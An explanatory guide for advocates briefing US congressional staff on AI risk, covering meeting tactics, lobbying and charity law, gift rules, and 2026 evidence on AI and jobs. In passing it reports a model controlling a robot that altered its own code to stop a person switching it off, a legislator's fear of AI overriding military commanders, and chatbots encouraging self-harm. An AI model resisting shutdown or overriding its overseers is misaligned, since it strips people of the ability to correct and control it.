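For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members. In the summer of 2013, the group was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It targeted all 191 representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, it found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

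The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three and picked one office from each group at random. That office received a meeting request on behalf of local "campaign donors", while the other two received the same request on behalf of local "constituents". The attendees were both donors and constituents. The researchers did not name them in either version or claim that they had given money to this representative. The email asked for 30 minutes at the district office or by phone, with the representative if possible and otherwise with a senior aide.

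| Most senior person made available | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Calling a group "donors" rather than "constituents" made little difference to whether it got a meeting. Donor groups got one 48.4 percent of the time and constituent groups 43.3 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. (At one point the article's text gives 51.6 and 56.7 percent, which are the shares that got no meeting.) The label made much more difference to the seniority of the person they met. 18.8 percent of donor groups met a legislative director or someone more senior, but only 5.5 percent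 of constituent groups did. If the label had no effect, a gap that large would arise about one time in 200.

The result for members themselves is less certain, because it rests on five meetings in one group and three in the other. The experiment is also weak evidence of what the meetings achieved. Nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and several of their offices had never answered the emails.

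Kalla and Broockman did not test requests from people who were neither donors nor constituents. Such people would probably do worse than the constituents if they sent the same two emails about the same bill. But an office may respond differently to a specialist who offers to explain an unfamiliar subject than to a dozen activists who want a cosponsor. Only about one in 18 of the constituent groups that got a meeting saw the representative. By lgonza's count, ControlAI's American staff reached members at a much higher rate, although they had months to keep asking.

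An advocate without local ties will probably meet a legislative assistant, but can improve the odds of meeting the member by bringing someone who lives in the district. Calling attendees donors is a bad idea for a charity, because tax law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns and the label may prompt questions about which campaign the money went to.

Getting a meeting is also poor evidence that the member can do much. A reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 told Akash in a reply that the least powerful members are the easiest to see, and that their staff spend much of the day making visitors feel heard.

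### Preparing

García Martínez searches Hansard, the record of debates at Westminster, for what a parliamentarian has said, and checks their role in their party and any campaigns they lead. The equivalent for Congress is Congress.gov, which lists the bills a member has sponsored or cosponsored and carries the record of floor speeches. An advocate who spends ten minutes there can avoid asking members to support bills they have already cosponsored.

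Akash practised by role-playing with policymakers he knew and asking them for blunt criticism. He also consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one prominent person told him not to go. The worry was that a clumsy advocate could make the subject look foolish to people others would later need to persuade. Akash went ahead, but he wishes he had written down and circulated his reasoning, because some people came to believe he hadn't consulted anyone.

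Two people led most of García Martínez's briefings. She keeps about 80 percent of what she says constant and uses the rest to try out new examples. She thinks meetings with staffers are the best place for this, because staffers ask more questions than legislators and say when they have not understood something.

### The half hour

Akash usually began by asking staffers whether they had questions about AI or wanted to hear about his work. Most asked him to start. He introduced himself and CAIS, said he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, and then let them speak. Some asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China. Many needed the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

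García Martínez recommends starting with who is worried. She first describes the 2023 extinction statement and shows the list of people who signed it, because if she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. Parliamentarians are often surprised to see the heads of AI companies on the list and want to know why they signed. She then explains how developers train AI systems and why they understand the results so poorly.

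This approach earns the advocate a hearing but doesn't settle the argument. A well-read staffer can reply that the companies are exaggerating to attract investors, or that Yann LeCun disagrees. García Martínez answers the first objection by saying that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Answering the second requires an argument about the technology, because citing other distinguished people doesn't show that LeCun is wrong.

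Torres (2026), in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, turned much of this advice into materials for meetings in Washington. One is a *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the advocate's own use, which divides 30 minutes as follows:

- 0 to 2 minutes: thank the staffer and establish credibility
- 2 to 7: who is concerned about AI, with the list of signatories
- 7 to 14: how developers make AI systems, the race to superintelligence and the lack of safety guarantees
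- 14 to 22: solutions
- 22 to 30: questions, the ask and a request for introductions

On this schedule the advocate talks for 22 minutes before the staffer has any set time for questions, which fits poorly with the sheet's advice to listen and not dominate the conversation. Staffers also get called away, and one who left after 20 minutes would never hear what the advocate wanted. It would be safer to mention the ask in the first few minutes, explain the problem in about ten minutes, and leave most of the remaining time for the staffer's questions.

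Some of the suggested replies also need checking before anyone uses them. If a staffer objects that experts disagree, the suggested reply is that they disagree only about how large and how near the danger is, with 10 percent as the lowest estimate. But LeCun disputes more than the danger's size and timing. If a staffer objects that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, the reply is that OpenAI's board tried to slow down and lost within days. But the board's stated reason for dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023 was that he had not been consistently candid with it. A staffer who spots one such error has reason to doubt the rest. The sheet's advice to admit "I don't know" when that is true is much better.

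### Advice from Westminster

The cheat sheet mistakenly describes the more than 140 briefings behind its lessons as "congressional." The figure comes from *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* by García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians in the United Kingdom. *February AI policy update* (Boyd-Wallis, 2026) also describes the 140 as parliamentarians, in a notice about a ControlAI job at Westminster. Just under a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI has separately given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

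The difference matters because García Martínez usually met the legislators themselves, and held only eight meetings with staffers alone. She says a British MP has three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none, so often nobody was available to study AI for them. Parliamentarians could also agree to sign a statement during the meeting, whereas a legislative assistant in Washington can't agree for a member and has to repeat the case to the member afterward.

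Some of her advice may therefore be even more useful in Congress. She recommends plain explanations and a few memorable phrases, because politicians who cannot explain an issue in their own words will avoid speaking about it. Staffers also need to be able to explain the issue themselves when they have two minutes to summarise the meeting for their boss. Her finding that a legislator's party made little difference to a meeting is less likely to apply in Congress, since AI regulation has divided American politicians in ways she could not have observed in her British meetings.

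### The ask

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has brought up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. That question is harder to answer for a member whose committees do not handle AI.

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* has three asks. The first is that the member request briefings, including a classified one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which any member can do within a week. The others are a prohibition on superintelligence under existing national security powers and an international treaty to enforce one. A member cannot deliver either of these alone, so an advocate who wants them needs to ask for a smaller step towards them, such as cosponsoring a particular bill or signing a letter to an agency.

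It helps to bring a staffer one request that the member would have to approve, such as cosponsoring a bill, and another that the staffer could act on without permission, such as reading a two-page proposal and sending back objections. The staffer's response to the second request shows whether the first has any chance.

Many staffers asked Akash whether he had draft legislation. He had only ideas for a licensing system, and he concluded that offices take people more seriously when they bring a short text written like a bill. He later helped the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, draft one. Two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, had met more than 50 congressional staffers by the time they discussed their model bill in *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

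Draft text is most useful to an office that wants to lead on an issue, and only about 10 percent of the offices Akash visited were considering that. An education committee member is more likely to join someone else's bill, so the advocate should bring that bill's number and a one-paragraph summary. The advocate should also know which parts are essential, which García Martínez compares to a building's load-bearing walls. If a staffer dislikes one clause, the advocate needs to know whether the proposal would still work without it.

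### What to leave behind, and what to send afterwards

Akash's written comments for the Commerce Department were more than 20 pages long. Halfway through his trip, he began carrying a printed page that explained CAIS and summarised his ideas, and he wished he had done so from the start. He also recommends business cards, which staffers seemed to love.

The four-page document that Torres prepared for offices, *AI Safety Briefing*, lists examples of troubling behaviour by AI systems, with the source and date of each. In one, a model controlling a robot altered its own code to stop a person from switching it off. Dated sources let a staffer check a claim before repeating it to the member. Four pages is a lot for a busy staffer, so the first page should contain the request and make sense without the others. García Martínez also brings recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask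 to keep.

Before leaving, the advocate asks whether a colleague might be interested. If she then has trouble reaching that person, she asks for an introduction. Akash got his best results from such referrals. Staffers introduced him to other staffers and, twice, to members of Congress. He sent a note to everyone once his comments were finished, and a personal one to those who had shown real interest. A good note arrives within a day or two, includes answers to any questions the advocate couldn't answer in the meeting, and repeats the request in one sentence.

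Staffers are routinely kind to visitors, so politeness is a poor measure of how a meeting went, as both Akash and García Martínez point out. Both look instead for actions that take the other person some effort, such as making an introduction or asking for comments on a draft. By that standard, most of Akash's meetings were unsuccessful. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help with legislation. That is 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, and he thinks finding them accounted for most of the trip's value.

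### When a briefing counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid advocates. It defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication about federal legislation or policy, made on behalf of a client or employer to a member, a congressional employee or certain executive officials. The communication doesn't have to mention a bill by number. A session that only explains how language models work probably falls outside the definition, but it becomes a lobbying contact if the advocate argues that Congress should license AI developers.

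A simple request for a meeting is exempt if the sender doesn't use it to try to influence the official, so the Millbrook email would be fine even if a paid advocate had sent it. Testimony at a hearing and written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt. A follow-up note that answers a staffer's question is therefore exempt, but an added paragraph urging the member to cosponsor a bill would not be.

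A person becomes a lobbyist under the act by making more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for that employer or client on lobbying activities over three months. Those activities include preparation and research for the contacts as well as the meetings. An organisation with its own lobbyist must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a single client. Both amounts took effect in January 2025 and rise with inflation every four years. The organisation or firm must normally register within 45 days of the lobbyist's first contact or hiring, whichever comes first.

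Registered organisations file quarterly reports on the issues they raised, their spending and the chambers they contacted, but they don't have to name the members they met. Unpaid volunteers don't count as lobbyists. Advocates in the United States who work for a foreign organisation also need to check the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which has separate rules.

### Limits for charities

Federal tax law also bars charities organised under section 501(c)(3), whose donors can deduct their gifts, from making lobbying a substantial part of what they do. "Substantial" has no fixed meaning, so many charities file a one-page form to choose a test based on spending instead. Their lobbying spending is then capped at 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget for charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total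 of $1 million.

Under this test, a meeting is direct lobbying only if the charity refers to specific legislation, including a proposal nobody has introduced yet, and takes a view on it. A charity can explain the dangers of advanced AI to every office in Congress without using its allowance, as long as it doesn't recommend a particular law. It may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation. ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages in favour of a law against superintelligence. A charity that ran a similar campaign would generally have to count its cost as grassroots lobbying.

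Suppose a charity with an annual budget of $800,000 has chosen the spending test. Its allowance is $100,000 on the first $500,000 plus $45,000 on the remaining $300,000, or $145,000. Its one policy adviser costs $30,000 a quarter. In the spring she spends 40 percent of her time preparing for and holding meetings in which she asks offices to support a bill. Her time costs $12,000, and travel and office costs bring the total to $13,500. She meets the definition of a lobbyist, but the charity doesn't have to register because it has spent less than $16,000 and expects to stay below that amount.

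In the summer she spends half her time on the same work, which raises the total to $17,500, and the charity now has to register. At that pace it would spend $70,000 a year, less than half of what tax law permits. So a charity can be well within its tax limit and still break the disclosure law by failing to register.

Social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) can spend without limit on lobbying that furthers their purpose, but their donors can't deduct the gifts. Some advocates run both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4) group and keep the accounts separate. Private foundations face a tax on lobbying heavy enough to rule it out for most purposes.

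### Food, events and travel

House and Senate rules forbid members and staff from accepting gifts unless an exception applies. The best-known exception allows gifts worth less than $50, as long as gifts from one source total less than $100 a year. It doesn't apply to gifts from registered lobbyists or organisations that employ them. Once the charity in the example registers, its adviser can no longer use this exception to buy a staffer lunch.

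The rules allow informational material such as articles and books, so a briefing paper can be left behind. They also allow light refreshments that are not part of a meal, such as coffee and pastries at a briefing. It is less clear whether they allow a registered lobbyist to buy one staffer a drink at a café, and the simplest solution is for each to pay for their own. The cheat sheet's advice to offer coffee came from a British story in which the MP paid.

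A sit-down lunch is harder to arrange. Organisations with lobbyists can offer free attendance, including a meal served to everyone, at a "widely attended" event connected to the guest's official duties. The organisers must expect at least 25 people from outside Congress, representing a range of interests in the subject. A lunch for 30 staffers and six AI researchers does not qualify, even if it is educational. Serving coffee and cookies instead would usually be allowed. A staff visit to an AI laboratory at the organisation's expense requires advance approval from their chamber's ethics committee, and stricter limits apply if the organisation employs lobbyists.

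## Connecting AI risk to a committee's own work

The Millbrook email says that advanced AI risk is not the main work of the Education and Workforce Committee. Many advocates would look for a closer link before asking a staffer for half an hour. They can create that link by adjusting four parts of a briefing: the entry point, the evidence, the messenger and the ask.

The **entry point** is the subject that opens the conversation. Jim Banks chairs the HELP subcommittee on employment, so a meeting with his office could open with his bill to improve federal data on AI and jobs.

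The **evidence** is what the advocate offers to show that a claim is true. Payroll records, for instance, can show whether companies employ fewer young programmers than they used to.

The **messenger** is the person who speaks. Adeel Khan, founder of MagicSchool AI, told the Education and Workforce Committee in January 2026 that MagicSchool's software drew on direct experience of education, according to CEC Pioneers' *House Hearing Considers Building an AI-Ready America*. Khan is a former special educator, which probably made him more persuasive to that committee than an engineer would have been.

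A briefer can ask for something the member's own committee controls or something any member can do. For example, a member who sits on no AI committee could still cosponsor Jay Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

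An advocate can tailor the opening topic, the messenger and the request to almost any member, although people dispute whether doing so is honest or effective. Advocates have less freedom to tailor the evidence, because it has to support the claim. A hiring study is good evidence for a claim about hiring, but it can't show that developers will lose control of an AI system, even if the member sits on a labour committee.

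### How members make the link themselves

Legislators often connect AI to their own concerns without help. On 16 April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The guests included a think tank president, a manufacturers' lobbyist, the chief technology officer of John Deere, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) listed growth, defence, chips and energy as topics for discussion.

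The members raised issues well beyond that list, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the office of Rep. Dave Min, who was one of them. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI systems from making pornographic images of real people. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy demand, and its effect on the climate. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

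These members all sit on the Oversight Committee, so an advocate who had prepared a single briefing for that committee would have misjudged most of them. The advocate would have done better to ask each member what worried them about AI and start from the answer. Committee membership is a reasonable basis for a first guess when the advocate can't ask.

Some of the concerns were also closer to loss of control than they first appear. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might reach its own moral conclusion and stop American forces from taking lethal action. He was describing a machine that overrides the people in charge of it, even if an advocate worried about superintelligence might welcome its refusal to kill. A briefer can get from that fear to loss of control much more directly than from unemployment.

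Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked directly whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the think tank president, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. A member can therefore raise the largest danger without linking it to a topic such as farms or schools, and a sceptic can still support a useful request.

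This is one event, and a reporter chose which remarks to include. Many of the members were also reacting to Anthropic's recent announcement about Mythos, so the news may have influenced their questions more than their committee work did.

### What the 2026 evidence says about jobs

A member who works on labour will probably ask whether AI is already destroying jobs. Researchers in several countries published evidence on this in 2026, and their findings are mixed.

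The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks AI could affect. After adjusting for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of assisting the worker.

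The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with records up to June. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, according to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026), a Polish news report. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Companies were mainly hiring fewer young people, not laying more of them off, and the researchers could not say how much of the gap AI had caused.

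German data look similar. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute, an economic research body, found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. However, total employment rose by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. One would expect the opposite if AI were reducing employment across the board.

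Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm to new graduates' employment in the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate and found none. They focused on the summer of 2026 because new graduates look for work then and because workplaces might finally be using enough AI for an effect to show. Graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

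Eurofound, a European Union agency, examined all 27 member states from 2011 to 2025 and found no disproportionate effect on the young, according to Infobae. Hiring slowed after 2022, but at a similar rate for people under 30 and for those aged 30 to 49. In Canada, youth hiring fell less in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the monthly hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 3.2 to 3 percent in those jobs, compared with a fall from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI.

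The American researchers could both be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but is not unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's data. Differences between countries and the question of timing are harder to resolve. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told Banks's subcommittee in July that some of the hiring slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that witnesses at that hearing mostly expected AI to change the tasks people do and how they learn them, and thought mass unemployment less likely.

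Counts of people who have already lost jobs to AI are even less certain. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 percent is fewer than 40 people. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, that share would be nearly five million lost jobs. A tracker of announced layoffs counted only about 185,000, and only some of those announcements mentioned AI. Both counts may be wrong because workers may not know why they lost their jobs and companies may not tell the truth about why they cut them.

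An advocate can fairly tell a member of a labour committee that some data show fewer openings for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, that nobody has shown broad job losses from AI, and that the cause of the decline is unsettled. A stronger claim is easy to contradict, possibly by the member's own staff.

### How Sanders's staff reached 97 million jobs

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the senior Democrat on HELP though himself an independent, has promoted a much larger figure. In October 2025, Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) put the number of American jobs that AI and automation could replace within ten years at nearly 100 million. The staff reached it as follows:

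1. They took a government-sponsored database of occupations called O*NET. It had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to rate each task according to whether machines could do it within ten years. The possible ratings were not at all, with a human involved, partially or fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation and gave its core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
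4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people who held that job in 2023, and added up the results.

The estimated total was 97 million jobs lost. By this method, fast food and counter workers would lose 89 percent of their jobs, or about 3.3 million, accountants would lose 64 percent, and truck drivers would lose 47 percent.

The most important step is the conversion from tasks to jobs, which the staff do not explain in their account of the method. If AI could do half of an accountant's tasks, her firm might dismiss half its accountants, or it might lower its prices and take on twice as many clients. The outcome depends on costs, regulation and what customers want, none of which the model rated. The ratings are also a language model's predictions based on job descriptions, and a different model or a differently worded question could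 have produced a very different total.

The staff acknowledged that nobody knows exactly what will happen and that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations. A briefing that repeats the 97 million figure without those warnings is less careful than its source. The figure is still useful in a meeting with Sanders's allies as a sign of what they worry about, but a Republican office will probably discount it after reading the title.

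Most of the policies the staff recommended would share the gains from automation more widely. They include a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 percent of their stock. None of these would make a dangerous AI system easier to control.

### Bills that would make companies report

Uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs has led to an unusual amount of agreement in Congress, because members who disagree about what that effect is can still agree to measure it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. The three Senate bills before the HELP Committee take noticeably different approaches to collecting data.

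| Bill | What it would collect | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports from large companies and federal agencies on AI-related layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining | Yes |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New questions in federal surveys, companies' data on their adoption of AI, and a disclosure if AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Only for mass layoffs |
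| Workforce Transparency Act | Anonymous, combined data on the tasks people use AI for, and where they use it | No |

Mark Warner and Josh Hawley's Clarity Act would require companies to report AI-related layoffs and unfilled positions (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*). The Department of Labor would publish the results for Congress and the public (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Including unfilled positions is important because layoff figures would miss a company that stopped recruiting graduates. But someone at the company would have to decide whether a vacancy stayed open because of AI, weak sales or a budget freeze. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat who introduced a House version in June 2026, complained that companies use AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers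 from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). A company that falsely blames AI for layoffs in a press release could also do so in its report to the government.

The Workforce Transparency Act avoids that problem by asking how people use AI instead of why they lost their jobs. Agencies could not draw adverse conclusions from a company's refusal to take part, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, which is unsurprising because it would not require them to do anything.

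A reporting bill can also move through a House committee quickly. In June 2026, the Education and Workforce Committee passed the AWARE Act, which would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect data on workplace AI (House Committee on Education and Workforce's *@EdWorkforceCmte Passes 11 Bills on Antisemitism, Student Freedoms, Workforce Policy*).

New York's legislature has gone further than any committee in Congress. That same month it passed a bill to require all publicly traded businesses, and any others with more than 50 employees, to report each year on jobs lost, gained or left unfilled because of AI. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) notes that failure to report could cost up to $500 a day. The sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, had first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped it because she had no good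 answer for where the money would go. In late August she was still urging the governor to sign the bill.

### What a labour committee can do

HELP and the House Education and Workforce Committee oversee the Department of Labor and can amend labour laws in their jurisdiction, such as the WARN Act, which requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Sanders's staff want the act to cover smaller layoffs and to make companies say when automation is the reason.

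Job training is another tool. In April 2026 the Education and Workforce Committee approved a renewal of the main federal job training law, with $65 million a year for community college training grants. Every Democrat on the committee withheld support, mainly because the bill would permanently move adult education programmes to the Department of Labor. Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026) did not expect the bill to advance in the Senate.

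Some measures that sound like labour policy fall outside the jurisdiction of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in October to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026)). The Senate Finance Committee handles unemployment insurance, so a HELP member could cosponsor the bill but could not move it through HELP.

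Committee members can also act without passing legislation. In March 2026, Warner, Hawley and other senators sent a letter asking for existing federal labour surveys to include more questions about AI, including how many layoffs and job postings relate to it (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A staffer can get a member's approval for a letter like that much faster than for a bill.

For someone worried about loss of control, whistleblower law is the most valuable issue a labour committee handles. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is therefore a good subject for a meeting with an Education and Workforce member, and an advocate can explain why it matters to the committee without evidence about job losses. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* warned the firm's clients that the Great American AI Act draft also combined rules for frontier models with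 provisions on how employers treat workers who raise AI concerns.

### AI in schools and chatbots used by children

The Education and Workforce Committee spent much of 2026 on AI. Its hearing series, "Building an AI-Ready America", opened on 14 January and had held five sessions by 4 March, according to Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce*. Later hearings covered higher education and AI's economic effects on workers. Its members may have heard more testimony on AI than many members of the committees that write AI law.

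The testimony was about AI adoption. At the first hearing, the committee heard from OpenAI's head of certifications, Khan, a digital rights advocate and a legal scholar (ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026)). A session on schools included a West Virginia education official and a Microsoft director (ACTE's *House Education and Workforce Committee Holds Hearing on AI* (2026)). None of these witnesses came from a group that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

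The chair, Tim Walberg of Michigan, said the goal was to help schools and employers keep pace with AI, and that Congress should not rush into sweeping new rules (WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026)). Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat, stressed how little time researchers had had to study AI. He urged particular care in schools and workplaces, where the effects may last (Scott's *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott* (2026)). At a February hearing on AI at work, Democrats focused on displacement and misuse by employers, while Republicans emphasised economic gains (ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026)). An advocate meeting a Democratic office could open with Scott's point about the lack of research, and one meeting a Republican office could open with Walberg's hope that people can use AI with confidence, which depends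 on AI systems being reliable.

The House Committee on Education and Workforce writes the laws that send federal money to schools and colleges, and can attach conditions to it. In July it advanced an AI literacy bill by Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, that would help schools spend federal funds on preparing students and teachers to use AI safely (House Committee on Education and Workforce's *@EdWorkforceCmte Passes 10 Bills to Strengthen Education, Support Workers, and Expand Opportunity*). The committee could also require schools that buy AI tools with federal money to choose products that have passed independent safety tests. It has less influence over lessons because federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling a school's curriculum.

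Chatbots that harm children give members of the education committees a more emotional reason to care. In September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Judiciary took up the subject because the education committees have no authority to regulate the companies that make chatbots or most other consumer products. Education members can set conditions on what schools buy, but that doesn't cover the chatbots children download at home.

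Cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm are better evidence about control than job losses are. Companies say they do not want their chatbots to do this, and they train them not to. When a chatbot does it anyway, the case illustrates that developers can't fully determine how a trained system behaves, which is one premise of the argument about loss of control. It is still weak evidence that people will lose control of AI, because the chatbot wasn't pursuing a plan or resisting correction, and its developer could change it or switch it off. Another possible explanation is that companies knew how to make their products safer and chose to keep users talking. If that is right, the deaths in these cases are evidence of negligence, which is a different but strong reason to regulate AI companies.

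### Agriculture, veterans and small business

**Agriculture.** Burlison named farming among the industries AI could transform when he opened the April roundtable (House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026)), and John Deere's technology chief took part. The agriculture committees oversee the Department of Agriculture and could ask it to assess how an AI-assisted cyberattack on connected farm machinery or meat plants would affect the food supply. The concern is realistic, because ransomware closed the American beef plants of JBS, a large meat company, in 2021 without advanced AI. However, it is a concern about misuse and has very little to do with a system escaping its developers' control.

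A member on an agriculture committee can work on AI without going through that committee. Hinchey chairs the New York State Senate's agriculture committee, but her AI bill is about employment. She promoted it in Rochester with union leaders and the chair of the state assembly's labour committee (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). They were much better messengers for the bill than farmers would have been.

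**Veterans' affairs.** Since 2017, the Department of Veterans Affairs has used a statistical model called REACH VET to search health records for patients at high risk of suicide. The model is far simpler than a modern chatbot and poses no risk of escaping human control. But the committees that oversee the department could require the department to test AI systems before relying on them, and to tell Congress when one acts outside its instructions. Other agencies could later copy that reporting rule for much more powerful systems.

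**Small business.** Support for small businesses is among the priorities of the American Leadership in AI Act, according to PYMNTS. The House did not send that bill to the Small Business Committee, which suggests the committee has little formal power over AI. But the committee oversees the Small Business Administration. It could hold a hearing on whether a ten-person firm can defend itself against AI-assisted fraud and hacking, and press the agency to offer practical guidance.

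### Why job loss is not evidence of lost control

An AI system can put people out of work without acting against its developers' intentions or resisting correction. An AI accountant could follow every instruction and still replace most human accountants. A system could also be dangerous without replacing anyone. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability, so it had little opportunity to replace workers.

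The two problems do share a cause, the growing capability of AI systems. A model that can do a software engineer's work for several days without help is more likely to displace engineers and would be harder to supervise. Evidence of displacement is therefore slight evidence of rising capability. Direct tests of what AI systems can do are much better evidence, because their results don't depend on interest rates or on how many people a company hired in 2021.

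Automating AI research bears directly on control. If AI systems do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, capabilities could advance faster than people can check them. Sanders's staff came close to this point when they wrote that engineers were creating their own replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements", but they treated it as a problem for workers. ControlAI wants to ban automated AI research mainly because of this same possibility. An advocate can use this link to move honestly from jobs to loss of control, because it holds even if unemployment never rises.

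Relying on job losses also has practical drawbacks. A member who supports AI rules because she expects mass unemployment has good reason to drop them if unemployment stays low, and Fairlie and Wu's results suggest that it might for some time. Even if she stays interested, she may put her effort into retraining. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, backed the Workforce Transparency Act by saying that more than a hundred thousand Americans had already lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs (Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*). Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, added that Congress could not stop at transparency, but the bill goes no further than that.

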